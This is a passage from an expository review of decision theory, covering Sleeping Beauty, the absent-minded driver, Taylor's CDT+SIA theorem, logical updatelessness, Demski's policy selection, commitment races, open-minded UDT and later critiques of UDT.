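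Halfing also has an awkward consequence that doesn't involve betting. A "double halfer" has a credence of one half in heads on waking and keeps it if she learns that it is Monday, so she avoids Briggs's Dutch book. But suppose the researchers toss a coin on Monday to decide about the second waking, and toss another on Tuesday that affects nothing. On waking, a double halfer's credence that today's toss lands heads is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, although both coins are fair. A thirder's is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that double halfers have to match their credence to the known chance for Monday's toss but not for today's, and that thirders don't have this problem.

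In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs a Dutch book that also works against CDT thirders, in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. Together with Hitchcock's Dutch book, it makes a case against CDT whichever credences the agent has. Korzukhin attributes the problem to CDT letting an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible. The penalty in the button-pressing case is one such outcome.

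### The absent-minded driver

In the absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, the agent's choice affects which situations it ends up in, whereas Sleeping Beauty's choice has no effect on how often she wakes. A driver can exit at either of two intersections that look identical, but he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1.

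If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. This is the policy that UDT recommends.

Now suppose he is at an intersection and wonders whether to stick to this policy. He reaches the first intersection every time and the second two thirds of the time. Under SIA, his credence that he is at the first is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he follows CDT, he considers changing only his present choice and assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other intersection:

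| | At the first (credence 3/5) | At the second (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The acts are tied, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. But suppose he keeps his credence of 3/5 and considers changing his choice at both intersections at once. The expected value of continuing with probability p is then 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. That policy has an expected payoff of only 1. If he also lets his credence vary with p, as a full EDT calculation would, he chooses a p of about 0.53, which is better but still too low. Both calculations double count the second intersection.

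### Taylor's theorem

The tie is an instance of a general result. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, considers an agent that moves through a series of states. In each state it observes something and chooses an act, possibly at random, and the state and the act together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent has no memory, so its policy depends only on its current observation. The process ends after a finite number of steps on average, and the final state determines the utility.

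For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of times that the agent visits state s. Let Q(s, a) be its expected utility if it takes act a in state s on one visit and follows the policy from then on. Under SIA, an agent that observes o gives each state that looks like o a weight of F(s). CDT then values each act at

Σ F(s) × Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over the states that look like o. CDT endorses a policy if every act that the policy might choose has the highest value available. The theorem is that CDT with SIA endorses every policy that is best from the start, which means every policy that UDT would choose.

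To see why, suppose that a policy sometimes chooses act b on observation o, although another act a has a higher value. A new policy could choose act a slightly more often and act b slightly less often whenever the agent observes o. Each visit to a state s that looks like o then gains a small multiple of Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), and there are F(s) such visits on average. For a small enough change, the total gain is proportional to the difference between the two acts' values. That difference is positive, so the new policy has a higher expected utility, and the original policy wasn't the best one.

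The converse fails because CDT considers changing only one choice at a time. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both, he should clearly never exit. But if his policy is always to exit, he is sure that he is at the first intersection and that if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gets him 1, so CDT endorses always exiting, even though never exiting would get him twice as much. A team can get stuck in the same way when no member can improve the result alone. UDT avoids this by comparing whole policies.

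The theorem covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that Omega asks for $100 then has a credence of one half that it is the copy. If it cares about what the original receives, it values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. UDT gives the same figure from the prior, although this agent has updated and follows CDT.

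The framework doesn't cover a predictor that reasons about the agent's program without running it. Taylor mentions Agent Simulates Predictor as a case it leaves out.

A reader proved a matching result for EDT with a double halfer's credences. A double halfer divides the credence in each possible history among the moments in it that look alike. EDT then counts the present choice as made at all of those moments, which cancels the division. Another reader asked whether dividing the credences and adding them up again achieved anything. The first reader replied that it gives EDT the kind of credences philosophers expect it to have, but is mathematically pointless. Conitzer's example shows that the result also fails if the agent's choice is evidence about choices made on different observations.

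### Two consistent ways to count

An agent can avoid double counting by updating on its evidence and crediting its choice only with its own act. It can also keep its prior credences and credit its choice with every matching act. In the betting problems above, these two methods agree on the largest loss that an agent should risk to win $1:

| | Update, credit one's own act | Keep the prior, credit all matching acts | Update, credit all matching acts |
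|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator bet | $99 | $99 | $9,801 |
| X is "Y1 and Y2" | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Sleeping Beauty, bet on tails | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Conitzer's rooms | $2 | $2 | $4 |

The agreement doesn't extend to every problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that knows it isn't a simulation defects if it counts only its own act as a result of its choice, and cooperates if it also counts its copy's act. Anyone who finds cooperation compelling has a reason to prefer the second method, and so to stop updating. *Operationalizing FDT* accepts this trade-off but calls it very unfortunate, because CDT works well with updating and FDT and EDT don't.

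### Where to draw the line

Under the remedy the post adopts, an agent should never change its credences about the physical world or mathematics because of an observation. But it should change its credences about mathematics, to some extent, in response to logical arguments, because otherwise it could hardly reason at all.

The remedy treats an agent's internal calculation differently from the same calculation done on an external calculator. Suppose an agent checks X with a chip that makes random errors 1% of the time. If the chip is on the desk, its output is an observation, so the agent keeps its prior, counts the matching copies and risks up to $99. If someone builds the chip into the agent, its output seems to be part of the agent's reasoning. The agent then updates as well as counting the matching copies, and risks up to $9,801, although the chip is no more reliable than before. The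 post admits that this boundary is "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't offer a better one.

One option is to accept the boundary as a convention. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024), a reader suggested defining the boundary by the agent's design. The designer specifies a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive. The agent is updateless about what comes through the channel and updates on everything it computes internally. The reader liked this rule because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and was willing to lose money in the unusual problems where ignoring a calculation would pay.

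Soto objected that there is no sharp distinction between learning by computation and learning by observation, as the philosopher W. V. Quine had argued about truths of logic and truths of fact. Even if there were one, other agents might not respect it, and might gain an advantage by ignoring some of their own calculations. The reader thought the distinction was clear once the designer had specified the channel, and that agents didn't all need to draw the line in the same place. But a convention like this only determines which side of the line the chip is on, and doesn't explain why moving the chip should change the bet by a factor of 99.

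A more principled line would be based on the cause of the double counting, which happens when the number of matching copies depends on whether X is true. If the calculator's mistakes were fixed by its design, so that every copy got the same answer to the same question, N copies would see "true" whether or not that was correct. The agent could then update to 0.99 and count them all, and still risk only $99. By this standard, an agent could safely update on any calculation that all its copies do in the same way, inside or outside their heads, but not on one that goes wrong at random. It also couldn't safely update on the proof of Y1 while counting the copies that proved Y2. To apply this rule, an agent would need to know a lot about what its copies are doing.

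The agent could also count only the copies that found the same proof. This solves the case of Y1 and Y2, but it doesn't help with the calculator bet, where the copies that saw the same display cause the problem.

Two further options don't need the line. An agent could update on everything and treat its choice as determining only its own act, but it would then defect against its copy. Or it could treat its own calculations like any other observation and choose a policy for them in advance, using the credences it had before doing them. Comparing the policies would still take some mathematics, so the agent would need to decide which of its conclusions to use and which to set aside.

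## How much to think before fixing a policy

Setting a conclusion aside is hardest when the agent has proved it. In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and pays the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit assigns probability one half to each case, so it values a policy of paying at $4,950, as it would with a coin.

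Suppose the agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even. In the ordinary game, the agent pays because the coin could have landed the other way, but pi could not have had a different digit. To pay, the agent has to choose as if it didn't know something it can prove. An agent that does this is logically updateless about the digit, because it uses the credences it had before it computed the digit.

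No agent can treat all of mathematics this way, because comparing policies requires some mathematics, and there is no obvious place to stop. Soto points out that the same issue comes up for the trillionth digit, the hundredth and the tenth, and for whether Fermat's last theorem is true.

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* tries to get the agent to pay without pretending not to know the digit. The agent considers a series of such games, one for each successive digit of pi, and adopts the strategy with the best average result. Always paying averages about $4,950 a game, so the agent pays even when it knows the current digit. But the agent has to decide which series its game belongs to. In a series containing only even digits, paying loses $100 every time. The choice of series therefore plays the same role as a prior, and Demski gives no general rule for choosing the series.

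### An agent that simulates its predictor

Thinking less can also help in games that involve no impossible worlds. In Agent Simulates Predictor, described earlier, an agent that runs the predictor's program and treats the result as fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It could have had $1,000,000 by committing to one box before running the program.

The predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can still work out by a short argument that the agent will take both boxes. Taking both looks $1,000 better to the agent whether the simulation shows a full box or an empty one.

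### Garrabrant's two obstacles

Scott Garrabrant identified two obstacles to building a good decision theory on logical inductors, which are market-like procedures for assigning credences to mathematical statements. One is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take, so a rich trader could make the $10 bill look worthless forever. Random exploration provides some of the missing evidence, but it can also mislead the agent.

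Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and also receives $100 times the probability that its own inductor assigns to its taking the five. If it takes the five 99% of the time, it usually gets $5 + $99 = $104. When it takes the ten at random, the inductor still assigns 99% to the five, so the agent gets $10 + $99 = $109. It learns that the ten pays better and switches to taking the ten 99% of the time. The inductor's probability for the five then falls to 1%, and the agent usually gets only $10 + $1 = $11.

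The other obstacle is that a logical inductor cannot be updateless about computations. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows whether a bit b is 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets $100 times the predictor's credence that it would take the $5 if b were 0.

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
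| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the five if b = 0 and the ten if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that acts on what it knows always takes the ten. If b is 0, the bonus isn't available, and if b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone with no secret to protect may still benefit from being evasive, because then their evasiveness reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players bluff for similar reasons.

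A Bayesian agent could solve this problem by choosing a policy from its prior. A logical inductor's earlier credences aren't a prior in this sense, because they don't form a consistent set of possibilities that later discoveries narrow down. Researchers also tried universal inductors, which keep a proper probability distribution over possible mathematical theories. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this approach confuses being unsure which theory is true with being unsure what a computation will output, so an agent could be updateless about the theory and still know the digit of pi.

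### Letting an early stage choose the policy

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski gets around the missing prior by using an early stage of the inductor in its place. To make a decision with n rounds of reasoning available, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of rounds, f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's later credences as its input and returns an act.
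3. Using the early credences, it estimates the expected utility given each policy and picks the best one. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n rounds, gives the resulting credences to the chosen policy, and performs the act that the policy returns.

If n is a million, a base-2 logarithm gives the early stage about 20 rounds, which is too few to form sensible credences about a problem whose description involves such large numbers. The early stage therefore estimates how each policy would do in an unspecified problem from the same series. When the agent later applies the policy, the policy can depend on the details of the actual problem and on everything the inductor has learned by then. "Take the act that now looks best" is one of the available policies, so the agent can still use what it learns wherever this does no harm.

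| Problem | Policy the agent converges to | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Take the ten | Occasional random policies |
| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi | Pay | The early stage can't compute the digit |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Take one box | The predictor can work out which policy the early stage picks |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | Only the later stage knows about the letter |
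| Troll Bridge | Stay off the bridge | Nothing prevents this failure |

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can do slightly better than always taking one box. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.96 then gets the million every time and an extra $1,000 in 4% of cases, for an average of $1,000,040.

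Demski also describes an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers. The creator examined the agent's code and would have run it only after predicting that it would plant them. Planting leaves the agent worse off, but never existing would be worse still. An agent that reasons from its own existence has no reason to plant anything. The early stage can pick a policy of planting if it doesn't yet know that the agent exists. This fails if the agent starts with axioms about itself or with sensory data.

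In the version of Troll Bridge that defeats policy selection, the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of a random policy. If the early stage can prove that crossing gets the agent blown up, it will never choose to cross. Any crossing must then be random, so the troll will blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem turns this conditional argument into a proof that crossing gets the agent blown up. Running the early stage for fewer rounds only delays the problem, because f(n) still grows and the early stage eventually finds the proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski expected this trader to lose its money once the proof appeared, but agreed that someone should check.

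Policy selection depends heavily on the choice of f. If the early stage stops too late, the agent already knows the digit or the prediction when it picks a policy, so policy selection has no advantage over ordinary updating. If the early stage stops too early, the agent's credences are close to arbitrary, and so is the policy it picks. A slower-growing f covers more problems but takes longer to produce sensible policies. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f.

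Readers suggested ways to avoid the choice. Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the very beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the agent's initial credences aren't good enough for it to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo proposed adding a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from harmful knowledge but also give more power to a stage that knows almost nothing. He thinks no general method can remove this conflict, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about it or was lucky in its prior.

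Policy selection lets an agent avoid logical counterfactuals by using ordinary conditional credences from a stage before it knew its choice. But the agent's credences about what would follow from an act can differ between stages, and Demski sees no reason to call any one set correct. The method also fixes the policy permanently, so it doesn't explain how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still endorse its earlier choice.

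### Doubts about ignoring mathematics

To play the game with a digit of pi, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this question may have no definite answer. A logical inductor contains traders that compute the digit by many methods, including some that no one has invented yet. To make them all produce the same false digit, Omega would have to falsify each calculation, then every mathematical fact connected with it, until it had changed all of mathematics.

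Omega could instead falsify only the calculations that it recognises. Suppose the digit is odd and two agents know this. Omega simulates each of them with the digit changed to even. One agent computes digits by methods Omega doesn't recognise, so its simulation stays confident that the digit is odd. That simulation is willing to adopt a policy of paying if the digit is even, because it expects never to pay. The other agent's simulation believes that the digit is even, so it refuses. Only the agent whose methods Omega doesn't recognise gets the prize. The post concludes that the game is unfair, since it rewards how an agent reasons and not what the agent does.

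The post also questions how much an agent needs to ignore. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. Before the game, the agent may look at a second bit that matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the second bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625, so the agent should look. This assumes that Omega keeps the second bit the same when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega changes that bit too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

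More generally, the agent should update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined situation, much as it could learn about a coin's unknown bias from Omega's demonstration tosses. On this view, the purpose of logical updatelessness is to influence the predictor's computation, and the agent needn't care about worlds with different mathematics. This is a more modest aim than being updateless about everything, but the agent must know what the predictor holds fixed.

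### Commitment races

An agent that simulates its predictor loses because the predictor has, in effect, moved first. When several agents can predict one another, each has a reason to fix its policy before learning what the others will do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger this poses to agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake.

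The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. If both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash.

An agent counts as committing first if it commits before it learns about the other agent's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. It can learn about the other's commitment just by thinking about what the other would do. Further thought is therefore risky, since it may reveal a commitment that the agent will then want to give in to. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and says that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible.

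Commitments that seem fair can also conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One calculates the fair share using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

For example, suppose the agents have $100 to divide, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33, so each gets two thirds of the most they could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each considers the other's demand excessive, and they fight.

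One objection is that capable agents would foresee the danger of committing too early and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that all of them would gain if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that a program can bind itself much more easily than a person can, by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he once resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

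Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't solve this problem, because it faces a trade-off. Information usually helps an agent choose better, but others can exploit an agent whose choices depend on what it learns about them. For example, a driver who swerves whenever the other driver seems determined never crashes, but gives any opponent a reason to act determined. If the driver instead commits to going straight, they may win, but they will crash into anyone who has made the same commitment.

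Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, others can still influence that decision, because it depends on everything the agent has learned. If the decision didn't depend on the information, the agent would be updateless. The theories don't settle how much to learn. FDT, for example, has to start from given credences about how computations affect one another, and an FDT agent may conclude from them that it should commit immediately.

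A critic objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since learning something doesn't make them abandon their policy. This is true once the agent has a good policy for every case, but Soto is concerned with how an agent with limited computing power gets such a policy, because its prior will leave out much of what matters. Another reader suggested that each agent design its decision theory to reward others for doing their part in a fair joint plan. Soto replied that working out such a plan requires thinking about the other agents, which a commitment race discourages. He accepts that agents may learn which kinds of thinking are usually safe, but doubts that most advanced agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

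### Policies that stay open to new ideas

An agent may also commit to a policy before it has thought of an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly. He moves first, and she sees his move. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if he foresees that she will swerve in response, while a "crazy" one always goes straight.

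| Alice's policy when he goes straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If p is Alice's prior credence that he is crazy, going straight is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if p is above 0.1.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She plans to go straight, expecting her opponent to swerve, but he goes straight, which makes her think of the possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent would keep to the plan and might crash. An open-minded one asks what credence it should have given to the new hypothesis at the start. If that credence is 0.2, going straight was worth −2 all along, so Alice swerves. She is still updateless, because his move only brings the hypothesis to her attention, and she doesn't use the move as evidence about which type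 he is.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal predictor can foresee that going straight will give Alice this idea and make her swerve, so he goes straight too. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They favor following the policy. This seems reasonable when the new hypothesis deserves a high credence, but it gives opponents a reason to suggest frightening possibilities.

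In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader proposed that Alice reserve some credence for possibilities she hasn't thought of. The reply was that this could prevent some bad commitments, but she would still have to decide whether to revise her prior when she thought of a specific possibility. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work, so their proposal doesn't yet determine what to do about the digit of pi.

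Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent that pays Omega, which returns a week later with the same request, based on the same coin toss. Demski notes that the agent's prior is still one half for each side, so paying looks as good as it did before. If Omega asks for $100 every week, the agent loses $5,200 in a year for the sake of a result it knows didn't happen.

Demski also worries that an updateless agent with a broad prior would obey imaginary gods. One commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian might also give up apples for life because it expects a god to reward this after death. The comparison works for gods that no evidence could rule out. But a Bayesian can stop obeying a god once it has evidence against the god's existence, while an updateless agent may continue because the reward was always in another branch.

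### Dai's list and two later responses

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai wrote that UDT had turned one large open problem into many, and that it might not even be on the right track. Dai listed seven:

- Values that refer to oneself, such as wanting money for oneself and not for a copy, aren't stable under reflection. UDT assumes that agents don't have them, but people seem to.
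- Commitment races also happen in the order in which agents reason, and the most obvious form of logical updatelessness doesn't clearly work.
- UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's place among observers as different preferences, without explaining where these preferences come from.
- A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
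- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.
- No one has settled how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, or whether the definitions lead to reasonable choices.

The problem about CDT agents arises when agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma and can't tell which opponents follow CDT. Suppose 1% follow CDT and defect, while the rest cooperate because most opponents reason as they do. With the payoffs from the twin case, a cooperator averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and a CDT agent averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

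Policy selection addresses logical updatelessness and logical conditionals. Macé and colleagues address commitment races, as does Soto, who argues that there is no complete solution. None of this work addresses values that refer to oneself, the source of preferences about observers, or agents that can't read their own code.

*UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts by Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, tries to make updateless reasoning practical for agents with limited computing power. It mainly addresses logical updatelessness. UDT1.1 compares every complete policy, which is infeasible even in short problems. A ten-step problem with two possible observations and two possible acts at each step already has about 10³⁰⁸ policies.

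Appel argues that agents are limited by information as well as computing power. UDT1.1 assumes that the agent's prior already covers how every policy would affect every observation, but it doesn't explain how the agent got so much information. An agent can't learn all this from experience if its environment could be anything, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards only agents that follow that policy exactly. Appel therefore restricts the possible environments and settles for policies that small changes can't improve. This gives up the coordination between branches that UDT1.1 was designed to provide.

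*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains which of the agent's earlier selves should decide. Waiting usually helps. If two acts both look worth 5 today, and the agent will learn tomorrow that one is worth 10 and the other 0, deciding today gets 5 on average and waiting gets 10. But waiting can be a mistake if an opponent can see a commitment made now and can't predict a later choice.

Appel's rule relies on the latest self that could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen the effects of the choice. For ordinary effects on the future, this is the present self. For effects on the past, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, it is the earlier self whose situation depended on the choice. For effects on other branches, it is the latest self that didn't know which branch it would be in. In the game with a digit of pi, the agent would therefore use the credences it had just before it learned the digit,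 which reflect everything else it had learned by then.

This avoids the single cut-off that policy selection uses for all purposes. An agent may also break a commitment if much more turns out to be at stake than its earlier self expected. But Appel admits to still being confused about when to defer to an earlier self. The eighth post in the series was supposed to give an algorithm, but the series' list of posts ends with the fifth.

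Cole Wyeth made a more basic criticism in 2025. Bayesians justify their rules by appealing to consistency among an agent's beliefs, both at one time and over time. UDT extends the demand for consistency over time to every commitment an agent would have wanted to make, perhaps even before it existed. If that demand also covers mathematical beliefs, an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth takes this as a sign that consistency can conflict with learning and so can't be the only standard of rationality.

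Wyeth's alternative is an EDT agent that chooses policies using everything it currently knows and then commits to them. This also addresses Dai's problem of logical updatelessness, because the agent doesn't have to honour commitments from before it understood their consequences. In the game with a digit of pi, such an agent would pay if it had thought of the game and committed to paying before computing the digit, but not if it first heard of the game afterwards. Wyeth concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself from its creation might make commitments while it knew almost nothing, and so repeat many of UDT's mistakes. Each time it made a change, it could at least use the mathematics it had already worked out.
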